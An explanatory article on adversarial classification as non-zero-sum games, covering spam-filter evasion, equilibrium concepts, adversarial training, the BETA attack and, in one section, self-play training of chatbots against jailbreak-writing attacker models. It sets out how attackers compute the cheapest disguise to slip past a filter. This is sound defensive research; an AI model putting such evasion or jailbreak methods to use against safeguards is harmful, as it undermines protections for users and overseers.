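# Non-zero-sum games between classifiers and adversaries

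## When classification becomes a game

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label an email as spam or legitimate, a card payment as fraudulent or honest, or a network connection as an attack or ordinary traffic. In uses like these, someone stands to lose if the classifier is correct, and that person can usually alter its input. The study of this situation is called adversarial classification. Much of it borrows from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, because the builder of a spam filter and the sender of spam each do better by anticipating the other.

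Most classifiers compute a numerical score from the input and then compare it with a threshold. *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page in Google's machine learning course, describes a filter that gives one email a 99% chance of being spam and another a 51% chance. Both go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if it is 0.95.

Such a filter makes a false positive when it sends a legitimate message to the spam folder and a false negative when it lets spam into the inbox. Raising the threshold brings fewer false positives and more false negatives, so the right setting depends on how harmful each mistake is, and the two are rarely equally harmful. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), an early game model of spam filtering, penalized its filter one point for every spam message it let through and 10, 100 or 1,000 points for every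 legitimate message it blocked.

A training procedure usually sets the scoring formula by fitting it to examples whose correct classes are already known. The procedure assumes that the training data and the data that arrive later have the same distribution, meaning how often each kind of input turns up in each class. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) describes this assumption as common to most learning algorithms. If the assumption holds, the error rate on examples held back from training is a fair forecast of the error rate in use.

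### How deployment changes the data

Spam shows how the assumption fails. Lowd (2016), in *Adversarial Statistical Relational AI*, describes a toy filter that adds up the weights of an email's words and blocks any email scoring above 1.0. "Cheap" weighs 1.0 and "mortgage" 1.5, so the filter blocks an email offering a cheap mortgage, which scores 2.5. The spammer then adds "Eugene" and "Oregon", which weigh −1.0 each because they occur mostly in honest mail. The score drops to 0.5 and the message goes through. When the filter's owner retrains it on the new spam, the weights of "cheap" and "mortgage" rise to 1.5 and 2.0, those of the two place names weaken to −0.5 each, and the message scores 2.5 again.

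Retraining the filter counters the spammer's trick but can also block honest mail, so the trick still harms the filter's owner. Under Lowd's old weights, an honest letter containing "mortgage" and "Eugene" and no other weighted word scored 0.5 and was delivered. The same letter scores 1.5 under the new weights and goes to the spam folder.

Real spammers behaved much like this. Dalvi and colleagues report that simple statistical filters did well until spammers learned to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones with punctuation, and that spammers devised new tricks once filters could detect these. According to Brückner and colleagues, card fraudsters try to avoid setting off card companies' alarms by adjusting how much they charge and at what kinds of business.

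Data also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the classifier. Concept drift is the general name for any change in a data distribution over time, and Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, list seasons, shifts in demand and ageing sensors among its causes. Many methods handle drift by monitoring the incoming data or the error rate, raising an alarm when something changes, and retraining. Dalvi and colleagues thought such methods would not deal with spammers, because learners built for drift let the data change over time but do not let the change be "a function of the classifier itself". Winter affects a shop's sales whichever forecast the shop uses. In contrast, the words "Eugene" and "Oregon" appeared in mortgage spam only because that particular filter gave them negative weights, and a different filter would have led spammers to use different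 words.

*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) distinguishes adversarial drift from other drift in three ways. Only the malicious class changes, the change depends on the deployed classifier (which the attacker has typically probed beforehand), and its purpose is to make that classifier fail. Ordinary drift tools handle this poorly. Checking the error rate requires a steady supply of hand-labelled examples, which are slow and expensive to get. Monitoring only the inputs produces false alarms, since many changes do the classifier no harm, and an attacker who studies the alarm can learn to avoid triggering it. Retraining can also fail if the attacker copies legitimate inputs so closely that the two classes overlap on every feature the classifier measures. The defender then has to find new features before retraining can help.

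Retraining can still be useful, as it was in Lowd's example, but it fits the classifier to the attacker's last response and gives the attacker reason to adapt again. More hopefully, Sethi and Kantardzic also point out that if the drift depends on the classifier, its designer has some control over which drifts can occur.

The attacks so far all happen after training. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) reserve the word evasion for such attacks, in which the attacker alters an input to a finished model so that the model misclassifies it. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker inserts or alters training examples or interferes with the model itself. The two can be hard to separate in practice, because a filter that retrains on incoming mail takes in whatever spammers have sent. The models of evasion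 treated here keep them separate. Dalvi and colleagues, for instance, explicitly assume that nobody has tampered with the original training set.

### Players, moves and payoffs

Describing evasion as a game requires specifying who the players are, what each can do, what each gains or loses, and what each knows when choosing.

The defender chooses a classifier C, which assigns a class C(x) to every input x. The attacker chooses a rule A that turns each malicious input x into an input x′ = A(x). The rule may leave some inputs unchanged, and an attacker who finds disguise not worthwhile will leave them all unchanged. Legitimate inputs normally pass through unchanged. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, treat normal behaviour as random and outside the game. Brückner and colleagues instead treat all senders of email, honest and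 abusive, as one player, which is mathematically convenient but fits poorly with the idea that a player has a single aim.

Write y for the true class of an input, V for the value that the defender gets from a decision, G for the attacker's gain from it, and W for the cost of an alteration. The two payoffs are then averages over the inputs that arrive:

- defender: the average of V(C(A(x)), y)
- attacker: the average of G(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))

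Neither player can work out a best choice alone because both rules, C and A, appear in both lines. The cost W includes lost effectiveness as well as labour. A spam message disguised so heavily that nobody understands the offer will reach the inbox but sell nothing. Dritsoula and colleagues centre their model on this trade-off between adapting to the classifier and keeping the attack effective.

Each player can have two kinds of knowledge about the other. The first is knowledge of the rules of the game, meaning what the other side wants and what it can do. Many models assume that both players know all of this. Dalvi and colleagues admit that this assumption is unlikely to hold in practice, but they make it because each side can usually make a rough guess. The second is knowledge of the opponent's actual choice. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the whole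 system, and black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs.

This second kind of knowledge determines the order of play. In game theory, a player moves first if the other player sees that move before responding. If a spammer writes a campaign months after a filter goes live but has learned nothing about the filter, the spammer and the filter have in effect moved at the same time. Most evasion attacks respond to something the attacker has observed, so *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) lets the classifier move first. *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning* (Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton) reverses the order. Its attacker commits to a way of altering the data, and the defender observes it and builds the best classifier against it.

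### What counts as a solution

A small example with invented numbers introduces the remaining vocabulary. An email provider runs either a lenient filter or a strict one. The lenient filter catches plain spam but misses disguised spam. The strict filter catches both but also blocks some honest mail, which lowers the provider's payoff by 1. Missed spam lowers it by 4. The spammer gains 5 if a message gets through, and disguising a message lowers the spammer's payoff by 2. Each cell lists the provider's payoff first.

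| | Plain spam | Disguised spam |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient filter | 0, 0 | −4, 3 |
| Strict filter | −1, 0 | −1, −2 |

A player's best response is the action that gives them the highest payoff, given what the other player does. The spammer's best response to the lenient filter is disguised spam (a payoff of 3 rather than 0), and to the strict filter it is plain spam (0 rather than −2). The provider's best response to plain spam is the lenient filter, and to disguised spam it is the strict filter.

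In a zero-sum game, the two payoffs in every cell cancel, so one player's gain is the other's loss. This game is non-zero-sum. When disguised spam meets the strict filter, the provider annoys honest customers and the spammer wastes effort, so both are worse off than in the top left cell. *Towards Adversarial Reasoning in Statistical Relational Domains* (Lowd, Lessley and De Raj, 2014) uses "adversarial" for both kinds of game. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) also covers both, surveying several detectors built on minimax games alongside the non-zero-sum game of Dritsoula and colleagues.

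A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. If the filter is lenient and the spam is plain, the spammer gains by disguising it. The provider then switches to the strict filter, which makes disguise a waste of money, so the spammer goes back to plain spam. The provider then relaxes the filter, and the cycle repeats. No cell of the table is an equilibrium, so the game has none in pure strategies, where each player chooses one action outright.

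The game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over actions. Suppose the provider runs the strict filter with probability 3/5 and the spammer disguises a quarter of the messages. Disguise then earns the spammer 3 × 2/5 − 2 × 3/5 = 0 on average, the same as plain spam. The provider loses 4 × 1/4 = 1 on average with the lenient filter, the same as with the strict one. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

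In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the other, the follower, sees it and chooses the best response. Suppose the provider leads and only pure strategies are allowed. If the provider commits to the lenient filter, the spammer sends disguised spam and the provider's payoff is −4. The strict filter leads the spammer to send plain spam instead, for a payoff of −1, so the provider commits to the strict filter and the cycle stops.

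A minimax strategy is the choice whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Here it is also the strict filter, because its worst outcome is −1 and the lenient filter's is −4, but this agreement depends on the particular numbers. If disguise cost 6 instead of 2, the spammer would never use it, since even a successful disguise would lose money. A leader who takes the spammer's interests into account would then choose the lenient filter and lose nothing. A minimax provider would still choose the strict filter and lose 1 to guard against an attack that no sensible spammer would make. Brückner and colleagues argue more generally that minimax is often too pessimistic about the attacker outside zero-sum games.

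### Robust models and the next round

The most common way to prepare a classifier for evasion is to make it robust, which means training it against a set of anticipated changes. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) gives the standard definition. For each input x, let U(x) be the set of altered versions the attacker might produce. A classifier's ordinary risk is the probability that it misclassifies a randomly drawn input. Its robust risk is the probability that it misclassifies the input or any member of U(x), so a single successful alteration counts as a failure.

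Adversarial training aims to lower robust risk by repeatedly searching for altered inputs that fool the current model, adding them to the training data with their correct labels, and fitting the model again. Lowd trained a text classifier that assigns a weight to each word against a simulated attacker who could change a limited number of words. The resulting weights were more even, so an attacker had less to gain by adding or removing any one word. However, Vassilev and colleagues note that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

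The outcome depends on the choice of U, and Benfield and colleagues show the problem with making it too permissive. They reworded a phishing email so that it warned of an account in danger rather than a compromised one, which was enough to fool a simple classifier. The reworded text had a similarity of 0.992 to the original, where 1 means identical. A string of meaningless letters fooled the classifier more thoroughly, but its similarity was only 0.735. An unrestricted simulated attacker would therefore choose gibberish, and the defender would lose accuracy by guarding against messages nobody would send. To prevent this, they propose a minimum similarity, such as 0.9, for the simulated attacker's messages. They concede that a defender seldom has the earlier versions of spam messages needed to estimate the right limit.

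A classifier trained against too narrow a set of attacks can remain vulnerable to attacks outside it. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers against attacks that may change every pixel slightly, then tested them on six other kinds of distortion, including simulated fog and snow. A score of 100 means roughly that a model holds up as well as one trained for that attack. When they increased the size of the pixel changes used in training from 4 to 16, the score against pixel changes rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but the average score against the other six fell from 42.3 to 37.5, and accuracy on clean images fell from 83.9% to 74.5%. An undefended model scored 14.0 on the six, so training against pixel changes did give some protection against the other distortions, though training against larger changes gave less.

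It may help to train classifiers against a better set of changes. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that even models trained against several kinds of change at once remained fragile to others. It proposes training against all changes too small for a person to notice, as estimated by a neural network. The resulting model was more than twice as accurate as the next best against five kinds of attack absent from its training. This approach suits images better than spam, because a spammer can make noticeable changes as long as the offer remains intelligible.

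*Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) models robust training as a zero-sum game in which the classifier moves first, anticipating the attacker's reply. If the attacker is confined to U and training has found the worst alterations in it, the defender has already allowed for the attacker's best response. Real attackers, however, can respond to the robust model by looking for alterations that the training search missed or that lie outside U. Kang and colleagues cite online advertisers who altered pixels in their ads to defeat ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which researchers got past 13 published defences by designing attacks for each of them.

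Deploying a robust model therefore starts a new round of adaptation. Kantarcioglu and colleagues concluded that the rounds can stop if each change has a drawback for the side that makes it. Spammers get fewer responses as they disguise their messages further, and a stricter filter blocks more legitimate mail, so at some point neither side gains from another change.

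## Why the two sides' payoffs do not sum to zero

In the notation above, a game between an email provider and a spammer is zero-sum only if V equals W − G for every input and every pair of choices. When classifiers are used in practice, this equality fails in several ways.

### Where the payoffs part

Attackers who disguise their data lose something that the defender does not gain. For example, a spammer may spend an afternoon rewording a campaign, but the provider gains nothing from that lost time. Brückner and colleagues therefore penalize the sender of the data by an amount that grows with the distance between the original and altered data.

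False positives matter only to the defender. If a filter blocks a customer's invoice, the provider may lose the customer, but the spammer neither gains nor loses. Brückner and colleagues note that delivering honest mail can be business-critical for a provider, whereas missed spam adds to processing and storage bills. The provider therefore wants to catch nearly all spam while blocking almost no honest mail, and a fraudster who wants to profit from stolen account details is not pursuing the opposite of that goal.

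Disguising an attack also limits what the attacker can gain from it, but the harm to the defender need not fall at the same rate. For example, a garbled spam offer may annoy the recipient just as much as a clear one. The limit is stricter for malware, which must still run after it is disguised. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) simulated attacks on a detector of malicious PDF files and let the attacker add objects to a file but not remove any, because removal could break the code that does the damage.

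Rota Bulò and colleagues say that researchers moved from zero-sum to non-zero-sum models because minimax was too pessimistic. Work on robustness has mostly kept the zero-sum assumption. *Adversaries With Incentives* (2024) describes the usual set-up as a zero-sum game against an opponent who wants only to raise the classifier's loss, and instead proposes opponents with their own goals.

### What pessimism costs

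Another game with invented numbers shows the loss this pessimism causes. Disguised spam generates few sales, and it hurts the provider under either filter because staff must handle it by hand. Each cell again lists the provider's payoff first.

| | Plain spam | Disguised spam |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient filter | −4, 4 | −6, 1 |
| Strict filter | −2, 0 | −7, −1 |

A minimax provider considers only its own payoffs. Its worst payoff is −6 with the lenient filter and −7 with the strict one, so it chooses the lenient filter. Choosing at random does not help. If the provider runs the strict filter with probability q, its average payoff is −6 − q against disguised spam and −4 + 2q against plain spam. Disguised spam is worse for every q, so the worst-case payoff is highest at q = 0.

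The spammer's payoffs, however, favor plain spam. Against the lenient filter, plain spam earns 4 and disguised spam earns 1. Against the strict filter, plain spam earns 0 and disguised spam loses 1. A spammer who wants money therefore sends plain spam whatever the provider does. The provider then gets −2 with the strict filter and −4 with the lenient one. The minimax provider chooses the lenient filter to guard against disguise, so it gets 2 points less than it could have.

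The argument for the strict filter holds only if the provider knows what the spammer wants. A competitor trying to drive up the provider's costs might send disguised spam at a loss, and the strict filter would then yield −7. The lenient filter, which minimax selects, never yields less than −6, regardless of who sends the spam or why. Brückner and colleagues consider minimax justified when the two sides' costs are known to be opposed. Its guarantee is also useful when the attacker's costs are unknown, because a defender can compute it without a model of the attacker.

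In this example, the lenient filter, which is the minimax choice, raises the provider's worst-case payoff by 1 point but lowers its payoff against an ordinary spammer by 2 points. If the provider expects a fraction d of spam to be disguised, its average payoff is −2 − 5d with the strict filter and −4 − 2d with the lenient one. The strict filter is therefore better whenever d is below two thirds, so minimax is the better choice only if the provider is quite sure that it faces a saboteur.

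A non-zero-sum model can still be too pessimistic about what the attacker knows. Rota Bulò and colleagues point out that many Stackelberg models give the attacker realistic aims but also full knowledge of the classifier, which real attackers seldom have.

### Games that are zero-sum in disguise

Unequal payoffs do not always change how the game should be played. The intrusion-detection game of Dritsoula and colleagues is formally non-zero-sum, yet it has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game. Its attacker chooses an attack v, its defender chooses a classifier c, and the payoffs are:

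- attacker: R(v) − D(v, c)
- defender: −R(v) + D(v, c) − F(c)

R(v) is the reward the attacker keeps even if caught. D(v, c) is a fixed penalty if c flags v and zero otherwise. F(c) is the loss from false alarms, which depends on how often c flags normal behaviour and on how common attackers are. Since normal users do not react to the classifier, F(c) does not depend on v.

The two payoffs add up to −F(c). Suppose someone paid the attacker a bonus of exactly F(c), so that the attacker's payoff became R(v) − D(v, c) + F(c). The payoffs would now sum to zero. To see whether the bonus changes the attacker's behaviour, compare two attacks, v and w, against the same classifier. The attacker prefers v if

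R(v) − D(v, c) + F(c) > R(w) − D(w, c) + F(c),

and F(c) cancels. The same happens if the defender picks a classifier at random, because the average bonus is then the same for every attack. The attacker would enjoy the bonus but could do nothing to increase it, so every best response stays as it was. The defender's payoffs have not changed at all, so the two games have the same Nash equilibria.

This lets Dritsoula and colleagues find equilibria by linear programming, a standard method for zero-sum games. It also means that a defender who plays its equilibrium strategy can expect at least its equilibrium payoff, whatever the attacker does. The defender loses nothing by assuming the worst in this game, because an attacker bent on hurting the defender would choose the same attacks as one who only wanted the reward.

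*A Manifold of Polynomial Time Solvable Bimatrix Games* (Heyman, 2019) proves a well-known lemma about games in which two players each have finitely many actions. Multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number does not change the set of Nash equilibria, and neither does adding an amount that depends only on the other player's action. If such changes can make the two players' payoffs sum to zero, the game is strategically zero-sum, a class that Moulin and Vial characterized in 1978.

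The spam game in the table belongs to this class, although minimax gave the wrong answer there. To convert it:

1. Multiply the spammer's payoffs by 1.5, which gives 6 and 1.5 in the top row and 0 and −1.5 in the bottom row.
2. Add 6.5 to the provider's payoff whenever the spam is disguised.
3. Subtract 2 from the spammer's payoff under the lenient filter and add 2 under the strict one.

| | Plain spam | Disguised spam |
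|---|---|---|
| Lenient filter | −4, 4 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| Strict filter | −2, 2 | −0.5, 0.5 |

Every cell now sums to zero, and minimax selects the strict filter, whose worst outcome is −2, compared with −4 for the other filter. Minimax gave the wrong choice on the original table because the payoffs included harm from disguise that the provider would suffer under either filter. Removing that harm corrects the choice but requires the spammer's payoffs, which a provider using minimax for lack of information does not have. The guarantee of at least −2 also applies only to the adjusted payoffs, and the strict filter can still yield −7 in the real game.

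The example also shows that the two sides in a strategically zero-sum game can share some preferences. Under the strict filter, both prefer plain spam to disguised spam, so the game is not strictly competitive. Aumann introduced that term in 1961 for games in which any change of outcome that helps one player hurts the other. *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games* (2019) reports that Moulin and Vial included strictly competitive games in their broader class of strategically zero-sum games, relying on a claim of Aumann's that later authors often repeated without a formal proof.

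Heyman's lemma concerns Nash equilibria. If the defender moves first, an amount that depends only on the attacker's action can matter again, because the defender's commitment may change that action. The class also looks larger in small examples than it is. When each player has two actions, only one number per player describes how the actions interact (−3 for the provider and 2 for the spammer in the original table), and rescaling can cancel any two such numbers of opposite sign. With more actions there are more of these numbers, and a single scaling factor has to cancel them all.

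### Which differences remain

The lemma separates the sources of non-zero-sum payoffs that can be cancelled from those that cannot. The attacker's loss from making a disguise depends only on what the attacker does, so adding the same amount to the defender's payoff cancels it. The defender's loss from false positives depends only on the classifier, as long as honest users do not change their behaviour in response, so it can be cancelled in the same way. The payoffs remain non-zero-sum if a gain or loss depends on both sides' choices together and is not in a fixed proportion for the two sides.

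The main example is spam that earns the spammer less when disguised but harms the provider just as much. Suppose a provider can block plain spam, disguised spam, both or neither. The provider loses 4 from any spam message that gets through, while the spammer earns 5 if the message is plain and 2 if it is disguised. To equal the provider's loss, the spammer's earnings must be multiplied by 0.8 for a plain message and by 2 for a disguised one. No single factor works for both, so the game is not strategically zero-sum. One factor would be enough if disguise reduced recipients' annoyance, and so the provider's loss, in the same proportion as it reduced sales.

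Penalties can have the same effect. Dritsoula and colleagues assume that the attacker loses exactly what the defender gains from a detection, and that this amount is the same for every attack. Rescaling would fix the mismatch if the two amounts were different constants, but not if courts gave longer sentences for larger frauds while the defender gained the same from catching each one. Dritsoula and colleagues think their model suits fake news and malicious apps, where the attacker has already made money by the time of detection, but not email spam, where a blocked message earns nothing.

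### A split that comes from the training method

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, arrive at non-zero-sum payoffs in a different way. Their attacker has no costs or business to run. It wants the classifier to make errors and the defender wants the opposite, so the underlying game is zero-sum, but problems arise when a computer has to solve it.

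Neural networks learn by following gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would change a score. The error count has no useful gradient because it stays flat and then jumps when the predicted class changes. Training therefore uses a surrogate loss, a smooth quantity that stands in for the error count. The usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class.

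The surrogate suits the defender because it is an upper bound on the error, so pushing it down limits the error as well. Standard adversarial training also gives it to the attacker, who tries to push it up. But raising an upper bound does not have to raise the thing underneath. Robey and colleagues illustrate this with two sets of predicted probabilities. Take ten classes, of which the first is correct:

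- One altered image gets probability 0.11 for the correct class, 0.09 for one wrong class and 0.10 for each of the others. The model is very unsure but still right, and its cross-entropy is 2.21.
- Another gets 0.49 for the correct class and 0.51 for one wrong class. The model is wrong, but its cross-entropy is only 0.71.

An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy chooses the first image and fails, even though another image would have succeeded. The defender then trains on the failed attack, so training may not make the model more robust to the attacks that matter.

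Their remedy gives the attacker a different objective. Let f_j(x) be the model's score for class j and y the correct class. The margin of a wrong class j is f_j(x) − f_y(x), which is positive when the model prefers j to the correct answer. The two players now solve a bilevel problem:

- defender: choose the model's weights to minimize the average cross-entropy on the altered inputs x + η*
- attacker: for each x, choose the alteration η*, no larger than a limit ε, that gives the highest margin over all wrong classes

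Maximizing the margin, unlike maximizing cross-entropy, always gives the attacker an alteration that fools the model if one exists within the limit. Such an alteration exists exactly when the highest achievable margin is positive.

A second example in the paper shows why aiming at one class helps the attacker. A classifier with three classes gives the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁ to a point (x₁, x₂). The point (0, −1) belongs to the first class and scores 1, 0 and 0. The attacker may move it by at most 0.8. Maximizing cross-entropy takes both other classes into account, and because raising one of their scores lowers the other equally, the point moves straight up to (0, −0.2). The scores there are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the classifier is still right. Maximizing the third class's margin over the first moves the point diagonally to about (0.57, −0.43), where the first class scores 0.43 and the third 0.57,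 so the attack succeeds.

The resulting algorithm, Best Targeted Attack (BETA), starts with a small alteration for each wrong class and repeatedly adjusts it to raise that class's margin, pulling it back within the limit after every step. It then keeps the alteration with the highest margin. The training version, BETA-AT, runs this attack on a training example and updates the model's weights to reduce the cross-entropy on the altered example. The exactness result assumes that the attacker finds the best alteration. With a neural network, a gradient search may miss it, so BETA can fail to find an attack that exists.

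Robey and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, allowing each colour value to change by up to 8/255 of its range. They compared it with training on projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual attack, which raises the cross-entropy in small steps, and with MART, a refinement of PGD training. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly. "Best" is the model version that did best on held-out data during training, and "last" is the version at the end. APGD is a PGD attack that adjusts its step size automatically.

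| Training method | No attack, last | 40-step PGD, best | 40-step PGD, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.21 | 45.91 | 39.45 | 44.36 | 42.62 |
| MART, 10 steps | 77.20 | 48.41 | 41.55 | 45.00 | 42.90 |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 85.30 | 45.22 | 45.00 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 81.72 | 49.20 | 48.70 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

The gap between "best" and "last" measures robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack peaks partway through training and then falls. Against 40-step PGD, the gap was 6.5 points for the PGD-trained model and 0.2 for the 10-step BETA-AT model. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting comes from giving the attacker the wrong objective.

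The evidence for that conclusion is weaker under APGD, where the PGD-trained model lost only 1.7 points and finished 1.5 points behind 10-step BETA-AT. If practitioners monitor held-out data and stop training at the best version, the two methods perform almost equally under both attacks. BETA-AT is also considerably slower to train because it runs a separate attack for each wrong class.

BETA does better at testing finished models. On nine leading robust models, its accuracy estimates came within 0.17 points of those from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and it ran about five times faster. However, an existing attack that also targets one wrong class at a time came just as close. This result supports the argument about margins more than the need for a new algorithm.

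Robey's *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the non-zero-sum formulation and its claims, but researchers still use the older minimax formulation. For example, *S2O* (2026) proposes an improvement to adversarial training, which it defines as a minimax problem.

### The same dispute over language models

Since 2025, researchers have had a similar disagreement about training chatbots to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get harmful answers. Such a chatbot is partly a classifier, since it has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. One approach trains the chatbot against a second player that writes jailbreaks.

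*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses a zero-sum game between attacker and defender to obtain a safety guarantee. The defender can always refuse and earn a reward of zero, so its average reward at a Nash equilibrium cannot be negative. The attacker is already doing as much damage as possible at that equilibrium, so no other prompt can push the average below zero either. This last step needs the zero-sum assumption, because an attacker with other aims might have no reason to send a damaging prompt. *MAGIC* (2026) objects that the guarantee covers only the average over the defender's possible responses, so a single response could still be unsafe. It offers a guarantee for each possible response in a game where the attacker moves first.

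In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) reject the zero-sum payoff because an attacker that gains whatever the defender loses can win too easily. It only has to provoke gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. Benfield and colleagues had the same problem with meaningless phishing emails. Paulus and colleagues instead reward the attacker for making the defender comply with a harmful request or deflect a harmless one. The attacker must also preserve the meaning of the original request.

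Paulus and colleagues' defender, built on the model Qwen2.5-7B, gave harmful answers to 4.7% of the adversarial prompts in the HarmBench benchmark, compared with 31.6% for the original model and 16.8% for one trained by the zero-sum method. The new payoff probably accounts for only part of this improvement, because they also used separate models for the two players and had the judge compare pairs of responses instead of scoring each one. A version that kept the new payoff and separate models, but scored responses individually and used a training algorithm closer to the zero-sum method's, gave harmful answers to 14.9% of the prompts.

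## The attacker's best response to a fixed classifier

An attacker who faces a fixed classifier has an ordinary optimization problem. The attacker chooses which inputs to alter, and how, to maximize the gain from getting through minus the cost of the alterations. Dalvi and colleagues solved this problem for a spam filter and then worked out how the defender should change the filter in response. They concentrated on a single round, with one move by each side, partly because the huge number of possible strategies made a full equilibrium impractical to compute.

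The defender's and attacker's payoffs are the two averages introduced earlier, except that the defender's payoff also subtracts the cost of measuring the features the classifier uses. This cost is close to zero for spam, because a program only has to count words, but in counter-terrorism a measurement can require many staff and expensive equipment. The attacker's cost W is the sum of the costs of the individual changes to an input. The attacker's gain G is zero for honest mail, so the attacker cares only about spam. The value of a successful disguise, g, is the attacker's gain from a delivered spam message minus the gain from a blocked one.

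### The cheapest disguise

The filter in question is naive Bayes, then the standard classifier for spam. It estimates from training mail how often each feature turns up in spam and in honest mail, and it treats the features as independent of one another within each class. Under that assumption, the odds that a message is spam are a product with one factor per feature, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

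score(x) = log [P(spam) / P(honest)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | honest)]

Each term after the first is the log-odds of one feature. A word that occurs in 4% of spam and 1% of honest mail adds log 4, or about 1.4, to the score of a message that contains it. A word with these frequencies reversed subtracts the same amount.

The threshold follows from the defender's payoffs, which are the penalties described earlier plus 1 point for each correct decision. In the mildest setting, the defender loses 10 points for blocking an honest message and 1 for missing spam. If p is the probability that a message is spam, blocking it scores p − 10(1 − p) on average and delivering it scores (1 − p) − p. Blocking is better when p/(1 − p) exceeds 11/2, so the filter blocks a message only if it is more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as honest mail. If the penalty for blocking an honest message is 1,000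 points, the threshold is 500.5.

Because the score is a sum, a change to one feature lowers it by the same amount whatever else the attacker changes. Let the gap be the amount by which a message's score exceeds the threshold, dₖ the drop in score from change k, and wₖ the cost of that change. The attacker then has to solve an integer program, an optimization problem whose variables must be whole numbers:

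minimize Σ wₖzₖ subject to Σ dₖzₖ ≥ gap

Here zₖ is 1 if the attacker makes change k and 0 otherwise. A further constraint allows each feature only one new value.

Suppose the attacker must lower the score by at least 3. Change a lowers it by 2 at a cost of 5, change b by 1.5 at a cost of 4, and change c by 3 at a cost of 12. Neither a nor b is enough alone, but together they lower the score by 3.5 at a cost of 9. Every other option that works includes c and so costs at least 12. The cheapest disguise is therefore a and b.

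With three changes the attacker can check all eight combinations, but each further change doubles the number. Ranking the changes by drop per unit of cost does not always find the lowest-cost disguise. If c cost 8 instead of 12, c alone would be the best choice, but a would rank first because its ratio is higher (0.4 against 0.375). An attacker who started with a would face a total cost of at least 9.

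Dalvi and colleagues show that finding the lowest-cost disguise is NP-hard because it contains the knapsack problem, in which a hiker wants to carry the most valuable selection of items within a weight limit. This is equivalent to leaving behind the least valuable selection that weighs at least as much as the excess over the limit. Choosing a disguise is the same task, with drops in score as the weights and costs as the values. A method that always found the lowest-cost disguise in polynomial time would therefore also solve the knapsack problem, and every other problem in NP, in polynomial time.

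The attacker can get around this by rounding the scores. In steps of 0.5, the three drops become 4, 3 and 6 steps, and the gap becomes 6. A technique called dynamic programming then builds up a table of the lowest cost of each drop, bringing in one feature at a time:

| Changes considered | 1 to 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 or 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 5 | impossible |
| a, b | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| a, b, c | 4 | 5 | 9 |

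Each entry is the lower of two costs. If the attacker leaves the new feature alone, the cost is the same as in the row above. If the attacker changes it, the cost is that of the change plus the cost of the remaining drop, taken from the row above. For 6 steps, change b costs 4 and leaves 3 steps, which change a covers at a cost of 5, for a total of 9. The running time grows with the number of steps in the gap and the number of values the features can take. Finer steps give a more exact answer but take longer.

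The attacker uses the minimum-cost disguise only if it costs less than g. In the example, the minimum cost is 9, so a spammer who gains 10 from a delivered message makes changes a and b, while one who gains 8 leaves the message as it is. The attacker can sometimes rule out disguise without searching for the minimum. The best ratio of drop to cost is 0.4, so a drop of 3 must cost at least 3/0.4 = 7.5. If g is 7, this bound shows that no disguise is worthwhile. If g is 8, the attacker has to find the actual minimum to rule disguise out.

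This attacker changes a message only as much as needed to get it through. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, also model an attacker who weighs how much to change the message against how innocent the result looks. This attacker may therefore push the score well below the threshold, which would make sense for a spammer who is unsure where the threshold lies.

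Dalvi and colleagues set g to 20 for every spam message in their experiments, but the stakes vary more in fraud. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) point out that a fraudulent payment of $2,000 can be worth far more to a thief than one of $200, and so can justify a more expensive disguise. Their attacker goes ahead only if the gain exceeds the cost by at least a chosen margin. They found that training a classifier against the same cost limit for every attack can make it less robust to attackers who value some attacks more than others. According to Kireev and colleagues, researchers largely replaced attackers' costs with mathematical distances after discovering that image classifiers could also be evaded. A defender who models costs needs only a lower bound on them, because a classifier that withstands an attacker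 with low costs also withstands one with higher costs.

### The defender's reply

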